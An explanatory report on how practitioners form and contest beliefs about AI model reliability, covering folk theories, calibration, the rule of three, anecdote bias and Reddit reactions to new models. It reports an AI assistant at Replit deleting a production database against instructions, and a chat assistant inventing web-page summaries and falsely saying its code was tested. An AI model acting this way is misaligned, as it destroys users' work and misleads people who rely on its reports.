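# How practitioner communities form and contest beliefs about the reliability of AI models

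## What is a folk belief about model reliability?

People who use AI models at work have to decide, often many times a day, whether to accept a model's output. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge collections of text and can answer questions, write code and draft documents. Few users have measurements of how reliable a model is, so they rely on what happened last time, what colleagues told them, and what others in their trade post online. They form working rules from this information, which practitioner communities (people who do the same kind of work and compare notes on their tools) pass on and argue about.

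A programmer might tell a new colleague that the team's coding assistant "is fine for unit tests, never for dates". A unit test is a short program that checks whether one small piece of a larger program works, and date code handles details such as time zones and leap years. For each kind of task, the rule combines an estimate of how often the assistant gets it right with an instruction about whether to use it. The rule doesn't specify which version of the assistant the programmer means, what counts as "fine", or how many attempts "never" is based on.

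### Reliability, capability and consistency

Reliability is how often a system gives an acceptable result on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. The programmer's rule includes none of these. If a generated test runs without error but checks nothing important, two colleagues can argue about whether the assistant is reliable when they disagree only about whether that test was a failure.

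Capability is a different matter: it is what a model can do at its best. Consistency is whether it does so every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured the gap with 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four attempts. They were right on all four only 85.8% of the time on average. Much of that drop is plain multiplication, since 0.97 to the fourth power is about 0.89, but it is the figure that matters to someone who hands the model the same sort of job every morning. (It is not a failure rate for ordinary office work, because the team picked prompts on which a failure would be surprising.)

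Consistency also affects how easily people can learn what a system is good for. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking database, and ran every task five times. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves the same half of its tasks on every run and an agent with an even chance on every task both have 50% accuracy, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. Users of the first can soon work out which jobs to give it, while users of the second will trade contradictory stories. All 15 models showed only modest consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

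They use "reliability" more broadly than the definition above, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and limited harm, and they deliberately keep it separate from accuracy. When practitioners argue about reliability, they usually mean the simple success rate. The broader meaning helps explain why that rate can mislead them.

### Folk theories, and why "folk" does not mean false

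Research on what ordinary users believe about opaque software predates chatbots. In the 2010s, researchers borrowed the term "folk theory" from anthropology and cognitive science to describe how people explained their social media feeds, because companies did not disclose how they ranked posts. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what the News Feed algorithm had selected. They collected ten folk theories and found that users made plans based on them.

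In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) asked where such theories come from. Their 28 interviewees, all aged 19 to 25 and from around one university, drew their theories from several sources, on and off the platform, and held some more loosely than others. Drawing on cognitive science, DeVito and colleagues also note that people judge a folk theory by its usefulness. For example, someone who notices that her feed mostly shows friends whose posts she comments on may conclude that commenting drives the ranking. If commenting more brings back posts from a friend who had disappeared from her feed, the theory is "good enough" for her, whether or not it is correct.

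Researchers have not settled on one definition. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, list four, which agree that the knowledge is informal but differ on points such as whether it has to give causes. Eslami and colleagues define folk theories as "non-authoritative conceptions of the world that develop among non-professionals and circulate informally". That would exclude a senior engineer's hunches about a coding assistant, which seems wrong for a report on practitioners. The definition in Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) fits better. Lin uses "folk" to describe the mode of explanation, not the sophistication of the person explaining, so researchers and policymakers have folk theories too. The phrase "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand in a specific critique of very large models, their data and their harms. It became a folk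 theory when people detached it from that argument and used it as a general account of what language models are. Lin finds some truth in each of the six misconceptions. For example, developers do train models to predict the next word fragment, but it is a mistake to treat that as a full description of a finished product with search and other tools attached.

A folk belief about reliability is a belief about how a system behaves that a community holds from experience and talk, without systematic measurement. Unlike a folk theory, it need not explain anything. The advice "never for dates" may come with a theory ("it only predicts words, so it can't count days") or with none, and it can be sound even if the theory is wrong. "Folk" refers to how people came by the belief and leaves open whether it is true. A team that has watched an assistant get time zones wrong all year knows something, even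 if nobody kept a tally, though how much it knows depends partly on whether the cases it saw were representative.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

A programmer can think an assistant is bad at dates and still use it for dates. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. In this account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not have time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A deadline can also push someone into using a tool they distrust. Usage figures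 are therefore a poor guide to what people believe.

Statements of trust also need careful interpretation. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews conducted in 2022 with 17 developers at a large technology company, all of whom had used GitHub Copilot. One trusted it despite expecting that its suggestions might not run, because they were easy to fix. Another worried about losing "programming muscles", a concern that is unrelated to the error rate and would be greater with a tool that never made mistakes. Trust also varied with the stakes and complexity of the task. Developers have far stronger tools now, but a survey question about "trust" can still fail to distinguish these attitudes.

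The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or poor decisions, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who have to work around the result. People over-rely on AI output when they use something they should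 have rejected or checked, and under-rely on it when they reject something they should have used.

### Calibration error

Trust is appropriate, for Lee and See, when it matches what the system can do. They call that match calibration. For beliefs about reliability it comes down to a subtraction:

calibration error = believed success rate − actual success rate

Suppose the programmer believes that 95% of the assistant's unit tests are acceptable, when the true figure is 80%. The error is +15 percentage points, toward over-reliance. If the same programmer believes that 30% of its date code is acceptable and the true figure is 85%, the error is −55 points, toward under-reliance.

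A mistaken belief about a model's success rate does damage only if it changes what someone does. Suppose checking a test takes five minutes and always catches a fault, while a bad test that slips through wastes an hour later. Skipping the check then makes sense when 60 × (1 − p) is less than 5, that is, when the success rate p is above about 92%. A programmer who believes the rate is 95% expects to lose three minutes per test by skipping the check, and so skips it. At the true rate of 80%, the expected loss is twelve minutes, so checking would have saved time. A colleague who believes the rate is 85% is also too optimistic, but checks every test and loses nothing by the mistake.

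"Calibration" also refers to how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had improved at this, but had not consistently improved at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones. That second ability matters most to a user deciding which answers to check.

### Four ways a belief can fail

The simplest fault is an estimate that is too high or too low for the very task it is about, as with the unit tests above. Counting successes and failures on that task would reveal the error.

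A belief can also have the wrong scope. If a model writes 200 unit tests, 190 of them acceptable, and 100 pieces of date code, 50 of them acceptable, its overall success rate is 80%. A programmer who believes that "it's right about 80% of the time" has no calibration error overall, but underestimates the tests by 15 percentage points and overestimates the date code by 30. This programmer lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that varies with the separate functions of a system. Scope is hard to get right with current models because their weaknesses differ from a person's. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, so experience with text would have been a poor guide to how well a model reads a photograph. Wording can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did noticeably worse on instructions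 rephrased without a change in meaning.

A folk belief may also be out of date, even if it was correct when people formed it. Pan and colleagues treat the evidence for a reliability claim as expired once the model, the documents it searches or its tools change. In 2023, OpenAI released a tool that let GPT-4 run Python code, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a default. "ChatGPT can't run code" was true before the release, then depended on the user's subscription and settings, and then was wrong for anyone who had the tool by default.

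The last fault is that a belief can be right about the average success rate and still miss rare, severe failures. If an assistant fails on one task in 100 and the failure takes an hour to fix, the expected loss is 36 seconds per task. If the failure destroys a customer database and takes 1,000 hours to fix, the expected loss is ten hours per task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. One of their examples is the coding company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In their own tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Because such failures are rare, most people will form their opinion of a tool before they have seen its worst failure. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.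 Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### What users wrongly expect of programming assistants

Mistaken beliefs are easiest to document when the facts about a system are beyond dispute. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case in WildChat, an open collection of over a million conversations between people and a free chat service from April 2023 to May 2024. The service ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and its code is public, so the researchers knew that it could not open web pages, run programs, accept files, produce images or remember earlier conversations. A prompt that assumed one of these abilities was therefore mistaken.

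In one study, researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English-language conversations involving the programming language Python, then read the flagged ones themselves. Of the 754 left after cleaning, 450 contained at least one of eight misconceptions. In 221, the user expected the assistant to read a web page or other online source. In 85, the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 asked it to run code, and in 62 asked for an image or other non-text output. The other four misconceptions, such as expecting it to recall an earlier conversation, each appeared eight times or fewer.

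These counts do not measure the share of programmers who misunderstand their tools. The screening may have missed cases, the users were anonymous, and some seem to have pasted in homework without thinking about what the assistant could do. O'Brien and colleagues also note that they observed assumptions built into prompts, which is weaker evidence than asking people what they believed. Some users may have been testing the assistant's limits on purpose.

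The assistant's replies often gave users little reason to change their minds. Based on an approximate text search, it said outright that it lacked an ability in about 25% of the web-access conversations and 36% of the code-running ones. In other cases it made up an answer. One user asked it to look at a documentation page and received "key points" that described a different method from the one on the page. Another asked it to test its code if it could, and it replied that the code had been tested against another website.

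A false belief could even be useful. When a user gave the assistant a link to a well-known dataset about the passengers of the *Titanic*, it wrote code with the correct column names, presumably because the dataset was common in its training data. To the user, it would have looked as if the assistant had read the link. For an obscure weather dataset, it invented column names and the program crashed. The assistant then advised the user to check that the columns existed.

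O'Brien and colleagues looked at who repeated a misconception, using scrambled internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individuals. Of the 144 addresses that showed the web-access misconception, 26 (18%) showed it in more than one conversation, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all such conversations. The 62 requests for images and other non-text output came from 62 different addresses. One possible explanation is that people notice a missing picture at once and correct their belief, while an invented summary of a web page can pass for a real one indefinitely. The researchers also suggest that people whose request visibly failed may simply have stopped using the service.

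## How much can anecdotes show about reliability?

Users may not notice when a model invents a summary of a web page. But experience can mislead even someone who notices and remembers every failure, because one person's experience is usually a small sample.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of tasks, and that failures occur at random. The chance that 50 tasks in a row go well is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. If 1,000 people each run 50 tasks, about 364 will see no failures, 372 will see exactly one, and 264 will see two or more. Roughly 78 will see at least three, which is a failure rate of 6% or more in their own experience. These people could disagree about the model's reliability through luck alone, even though they all use the same model and report their results honestly.

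### What 50 clean runs rule out

The obvious estimate after 50 tasks without a failure is 0/50, or zero. The textbook margin of error doesn't help, because with no observed failures it also comes out as zero. (*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) warns against that approximation when events are rare or unobserved.) It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5%. If p is the failure rate and n the number of tasks, the limit is where

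(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper gives the rule for n above 30; with fewer cases it is a little too pessimistic.

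| Tasks without a failure | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Chance of this record if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 150 | 2% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | practically zero |

After 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) says it takes about 2,995 cases without a failure to show that software for reading invoices and bank statements fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Someone who runs 20 such cases every working day would need about seven months to reach that number, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then.

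The bound is a worst case, not an estimate, since a model that fails once in a million tasks would also produce 50 clean runs. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If each step of a five-step job has had 50 clean runs in separate tests, combining the five worst cases gives a 26% chance that something goes wrong, although nobody has seen a failure.

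One failure in 50 tasks doesn't narrow down the true failure rate much either. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,000 to more than 1 in 10.

### When failures are not random

These calculations treat tasks as independent trials with the same chance of failure, but real tasks often aren't. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations. If 3,000 invoices share 30 layouts, and the software either can or can't read a given layout, the record is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000.

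Language models can have the same problem in a less visible form. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models school maths problems with systematically varied names and numbers. On one problem for each model, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. In one of these problems, a juggler had 168 balls, half of them were golf balls, and two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. The model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls, but then gave two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. It tended to fail when the fraction was 2/7 and rarely failed otherwise. Kim and colleagues could only study problems on which the models failed often enough to analyse, so larger models' failures may not be as concentrated.

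When failures do cluster like this, the average rate may not match anyone's experience. If two people out of 100 have the ingredient that causes failure in every task they do, the overall failure rate is 2%, but 98 people will never see a failure and the other two will see one in every task. Each person can still use the rule of three to learn something about their own work, as long as that work stays the same, but not about a colleague's.

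### Why counting posts does not give a failure rate

A forum with thousands of posts pools far more experience than any one practitioner has, but those posts may not be representative because people choose what to post.

Take the same 2% failure rate, and suppose that users post about 10% of their failures and 0.5% of their successes. (These posting rates are only illustrative.) Out of 10,000 tasks, 200 fail, which produces 20 posts. The other 9,800 succeed, which produces 49 posts. Failures therefore make up 20 of the 69 posts, or 29%. In general, by Bayes' rule, if f is the failure rate, a the share of failures that people post and b the share of successes:

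share of posts reporting failure = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

The posting rates might be reversed among people who build an audience by showing off what a model can do. The same model's 200 failures would then produce one post and its 9,800 successes would produce 980, so only about 0.1% of posts would report a failure.

Only the ratio of a to b matters, because the odds of failure among posts equal the true odds multiplied by that ratio, which is 20 in the first case and 1/20 in the second. Without knowing the ratio, a reader can't infer the true failure rate from the posts. If 29% of a forum's posts report failures, the true rate could be 2% if people are much more likely to post about failures than successes, 29% if they are equally likely to post about either, or 89% if they are much more likely to post about successes. Collecting more posts makes the 29% more precise but doesn't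 show which of these rates is right.

Trends over time are just as ambiguous. If the model begins to fail twice as often, the share of failure posts rises from 29% to about 45%, but it rises by the same amount if users become twice as ready to post about failures. This is one reason complaints that a model has declined are hard to judge. Counting posts also works only if people report what happened to them. If they follow earlier posts instead of their own experience, which economists call an information cascade, their posts are no longer separate observations.

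### What one story can establish

A single true story shows that something can happen, which is enough to refute a claim that a model "never" or "always" does something. For example, one acceptable piece of date code shows that a model can write date code, and one bad unit test shows that its tests are not always right.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) mentions two well-known stories, that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management and that it failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Both were true, and people used them to argue for opposite conclusions about how good the system was. Together they show that a model can pass a hard exam and still fail a trivial spelling task. Neither shows how often ChatGPT succeeds or fails at such tasks, and both concern models that have since been overtaken.

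Someone who experiences a failure can sometimes learn more from it than someone who reads about it. A person who picks a task in advance, tries it once and sees the model fail has some evidence against a very low failure rate, since at any rate below 5% the model would fail less than one time in 20. A reader can't draw the same conclusion, because people whose first attempt worked may never have written about it.

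Knowing that a failure is possible can still be enough to act on. After one confirmed case of an assistant deleting a production database, a team can decide to set up backups without knowing the exact rate. If a deletion would destroy 1,000 hours of work and a backup takes one hour to set up, the backup saves time on average when the chance of a deletion exceeds 1 in 1,000. A team would need about 3,000 of its own sessions without a deletion to rule out a 1-in-1,000 chance per session.

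### Rare events in experience and in print

So far we have assumed that people draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Psychologists have found that people treat a rare event differently depending on whether they read about it or learn about it from experience, a difference they call the description-experience gap.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing which to play for real. One problem offered a certain 3 points or an 80% chance of 4 points. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had sampled it. Across six problems, the two groups differed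 by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience made people give rare outcomes too little weight.

The students who sampled typically clicked only about 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. They also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Since a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, relying on recent outcomes gives rare events too little weight even in a longer record.

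Other researchers objected that most of this is sampling error. They argued that people who have never drawn the bad outcome are unaware of it rather than misjudging it. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) sets out this objection and tests for an effect beyond sampling error. The distinction matters for theories of choice, but it matters less for someone deciding whether to check a model's output, because they will skip the check either way.

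Hertwig and colleagues used vaccination as their example. Parents could read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while few doctors had ever seen a case. If the pattern carries over to AI, a developer who has used an assistant every day for a month may behave as if its rare failures didn't exist, while a manager who has read a list of them may give them too much weight. This is a guess based on an experiment with gambles. But a 2% failure is rarer than any event in the experiment, so a user with only 15 trials would miss it even more often (about 74% of the time).

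### When stories outweigh statistics

People may find an anecdote more persuasive than a statistic even when they have both. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome would affect them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or the outcome would affect others.

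People are not always swayed by a good story. An office worker choosing a tool to tidy up meeting notes may be quite open to an error rate. An error rate has the least influence on someone in the position of a doctor who has just read about a tool that missed a tumour, even though a mistaken belief could do the most harm there.

Memory adds to the problem. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) report in *Stories, statistics, and memory* that people recall stories more easily than statistics. A team could weigh both fairly in a meeting but remember mainly the story a few weeks later.

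### From one answer to the next task

Nobody can try a model on everything, so people try it on a few things and guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this step the human generalisation function, meaning a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered a different one.

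They show why this matters with two imaginary models. The first can do arithmetic and nothing else. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But suppose users correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second is good at all mathematics. If they ask the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong, while the first, asked only arithmetic, will make no mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly, in economic terms, that a model with high average performance can be hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable.

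To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. People didn't change their minds for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to produce a change. They then trained a small language model to predict when a belief would change. On average, it predicted that a change was more likely after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

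Their most striking claim was that better models could be worse to rely on when mistakes have serious consequences. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but worst for a user who demanded 99%. The 99% result is weak evidence because all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and they came from 500 sampled question pairs, with the trained predictor used in place of people. The models are also long out of date. The finding about how people update is more likely to last, and later experiments have tested parts of it.

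Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard that people do, so an error on an easy task looks like proof of general incompetence. ChatGPT's success on the 414 school maths problems they used was unrelated to how hard people found them, but participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones and lost more confidence when it failed an easy one. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, current and expecting parents saw real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw errors that no sensible person would make asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable errors. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found a similar but smaller effect in ratings of a system that looks for people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by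 about 30 points when the system missed a barely visible person, and by about 12 points more when it missed an obvious one.

A preregistered experiment with 577 people did not find this effect on use. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed participants ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it worked. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' stated expectations of AI more. Together, these results may mean that surprising errors reliably hurt a system's reputation but reduce its use only when people can't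 see a pattern in the errors, which was easy to spot in this experiment.

The number of errors did matter, though less than one might expect. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates people had just watched, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. (Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have had doubts about themselves as well.)

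Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this slow updating directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images, and saw after every trial whether it had been right. On average, people moved their estimates in the correct direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs between unrelated tasks. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. The earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

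*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that people left their stated estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it almost as far as Bayes' rule required. The size of the surprise helped predict which trials led to a change. Some of the unchanged estimates may reflect rounding or fatigue, so the result doesn't prove that people ignored what they saw, but it fits with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most single answers change nothing. A practitioner's opinion of a tool may therefore rest on the few episodes that changed it.

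### What anecdotes are good for

Anecdotes are still useful because they can reveal types of failure that benchmarks miss. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can only count failures on the tasks its designers thought to include. Someone had to notice the "strawberry" failure before anyone could test for it. A large group of users covers far more kinds of work than any test designer can imagine, and the bias in what they report matters little for finding new types of failure.

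A well-described failure can also be more informative than a single data point when failures cluster, as they did in the maths problems. If a user writes down the exact input, others can change one thing at a time until they find the cause. If failures were scattered at random, a report of one would be little help in predicting the next. A colleague can check "it gets two sevenths of 84 wrong, every time" in a minute, but can do almost nothing with "it got my juggling problem wrong".

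Kim and colleagues' method for measuring very rare failures works in a similar way. Ordinary random testing needs about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. Their algorithm repeatedly tests more inputs like those that have already failed, which in the best case cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. It makes no progress until it has found at least one failure, which a good anecdote could presumably supply.

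The algorithm oversamples failure-prone inputs, so its raw results would greatly exaggerate the failure rate. It corrects for this by giving each result less weight the more it oversampled that kind of input. Forum users also over-report failures or successes, but nobody knows by how much, so their reports can't be corrected the same way. Testers can use these reports to decide what to test, but they have to measure the failure rate themselves.

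Anecdotes leave out failures that people don't notice, and warning others about known failures doesn't always help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people a model's known failure patterns before they predicted where it would fail. Their predictions improved in ten school and professional subjects and got worse in four, apparently because it is hard to tell whether a new question fits a description of old failures.

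## How do individual reports become a community's shared belief?

Developers often read or watch other people's experiences with an AI tool before trying it themselves. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2022. All 17 read or joined online discussions about AI coding tools, and they used tools such as GitHub Copilot, Tabnine and Kite, which mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Those versions of the tools are long out of date, but the interviews record how developers formed opinions when the technology was new to nearly everyone.

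The developers went to online communities partly to learn what a tool could do. They preferred posts that showed someone working on a real project, including the places where the tool failed. One decided to try Copilot after watching a video of somebody using it. Another learned from other users that Kite was weak in some programming languages, and decided to stick to one language. A third read that Tabnine had written 20% to 30% of the code in a file, found that it mostly just finished lines, and stopped using it in disappointment. (The two accounts may not even conflict, since finishing enough lines could add up to a fifth of a file.)

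Developers also used communities to judge particular pieces of code. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, they looked at votes, comments and the author's record. If the person who asked a question had accepted an answer, someone had probably run the code, which nobody could assume about a new suggestion from Copilot. But votes can mislead. One developer imagined a thousand people voting for a solution while two security specialists warned in the comments that it was dangerous.

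Cheng and colleagues then showed 11 other developers mock-ups of Copilot that displayed how many users had accepted, edited or rejected each suggestion. One developer was ready to use a suggestion because 578 other people had at least seen it. Another objected that other people's acceptance had nothing to do with whether the code would work in his project. A third often asked Copilot for code just to experiment, intending to reject it. An acceptance rate therefore measures what people did with suggestions, which may differ considerably from how often the suggestions were right.

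Many posts also left out the settings and project details that readers needed to reproduce a result. More recent studies suggest that communities now ask for them. On r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers, *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) counted 100 cases of members asking for more detail about what someone had posted, and 27 of members asking about others' experience with it. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes Reddit communities where an automated comment asks anyone who posts a ChatGPT screenshot to add the prompt or a link to the conversation. Readers can then try the same prompt.

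### War stories about photocopiers

People shared work stories about unreliable machines long before AI. The classic account is *Talking about Machines* (1996). Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, studied the company's photocopier repair technicians. Officially, a technician only needed to read the service documentation and use hand tools, but technicians improvised a great deal and constantly told each other "war stories" about difficult repairs.

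*Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) calls these stories the technicians' "community memory" because they pass on what one person learned to colleagues who weren't there. A good story includes the situation as well as the facts about the machine. In an invented example, a technician says that an error code turned out to mean a faulty power supply, and adds that the copier was old and stood in a damp basement. A colleague can then judge whether the same explanation is likely for a new copier in a dry office. The rule "never for dates" from the start of this report no longer includes the situation it came from.

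Orr observed that technicians' war stories were credible because they came from a specific person whose competence the others could take into account (quoted in Cox, 2007, *Reproducing Knowledge*). Among strangers, badges and vote counts are a rough substitute for knowing the speaker. But technicians also told stories to show their own competence, so even trusted colleagues had a reason to choose stories that made them look good.

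Xerox later built Eureka, a database of fixes that technicians submitted and experts checked. Cox argues that Eureka lost much of what Orr had described, including the conversations in which technicians worked out problems together and the history of each machine. Cox doesn't deny that Eureka worked or that it saved Xerox money. Eureka also had an expert check, which ordinary war stories lacked and most forum posts about AI still lack.

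Another advantage of photocopier stories was that the technician could usually see whether the copier worked after a repair. Someone who shares a prompt that supposedly fixed a model's summaries may never have checked them against the original texts, and the model may give a different answer the next time.

### Experience that people keep to themselves

Colleagues can only learn from uses of AI that they know about. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in jobs such as law, accounting and marketing between December 2024 and January 2025. Tips from colleagues helped the interviewees discover what the tools could do. But the interviewees also saw removing every sign of AI use as a mark of expertise. The paper also cites a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 53% of employees did not tell their employers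 that they used generative AI.

Programmers also have reasons to keep quiet. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one developer reported much less trust that colleagues who used AI heavily knew what their own code did. Another was unwilling to risk their reputation on an AI answer without finding support for it elsewhere.

If skilled users hide their successes, their colleagues will probably notice AI mostly when somebody uses it badly, such as in a report full of stock phrases, and may underestimate how useful it is. On social media, where people selectively post their successes, readers may overestimate it. The same person could therefore encounter conflicting opinions of the same model at work and online.

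### How Reddit reacted to new models

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) is the largest study of how such opinions change over time. It covers 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025, and compares posts from before and after the release of new AI models. For OpenAI's models, it uses the 46 days on either side of each release.

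There were too many posts for the researchers to read themselves, so they used a language model to classify them. It first identified which AI models each post mentioned, then labelled posts that mentioned only one as positive, negative or neutral about that model. Separately, it generated themes such as "Pricing & Limits", and the researchers merged 4,979 raw themes into 236. To check the positive and negative labels, three people labelled 150 posts by hand, and the language model's labels matched the majority's on 82% of them. It was least accurate on posts it labelled positive, about a third of which people labelled differently.

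Across the whole period, 38% of posts were negative and 20% were positive. Among OpenAI's releases, GPT-5 in August 2025 drew the sharpest negative reaction, with the negative share rising by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share falling by 3.5. More users wrote that performance had declined or that the model had not lived up to the hype. But many were also angry that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the earlier model they were used to, and some said they had lost a companion. Their complaints about losing GPT-4o could be justified even if GPT-5 made fewer mistakes. After GPT-5.1 came out, the negative share fell by 4.3 points.

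When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about an "Expectation Gap", a mismatch between what users expected and what the model could do, rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest increase for any theme in the study. Yet the balance of positive and negative posts did not change significantly. OpenAI had demonstrated live voice and video features that most users could not use yet, and people were asking when they would get them. Someone who saw only the 19.4-point rise might wrongly conclude that the model had disappointed people who tried it.

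That figure may also be too precise. The language model processed the posts in 365 batches and scored each post only against themes found in the same batch. The final list includes several overlapping themes, such as "Expectation Gap", "Feature Expectation Gap" and "Expectation Mismatch". A theme could therefore appear to rise partly because more batches used that name for it. The positive and negative labels don't have this problem.

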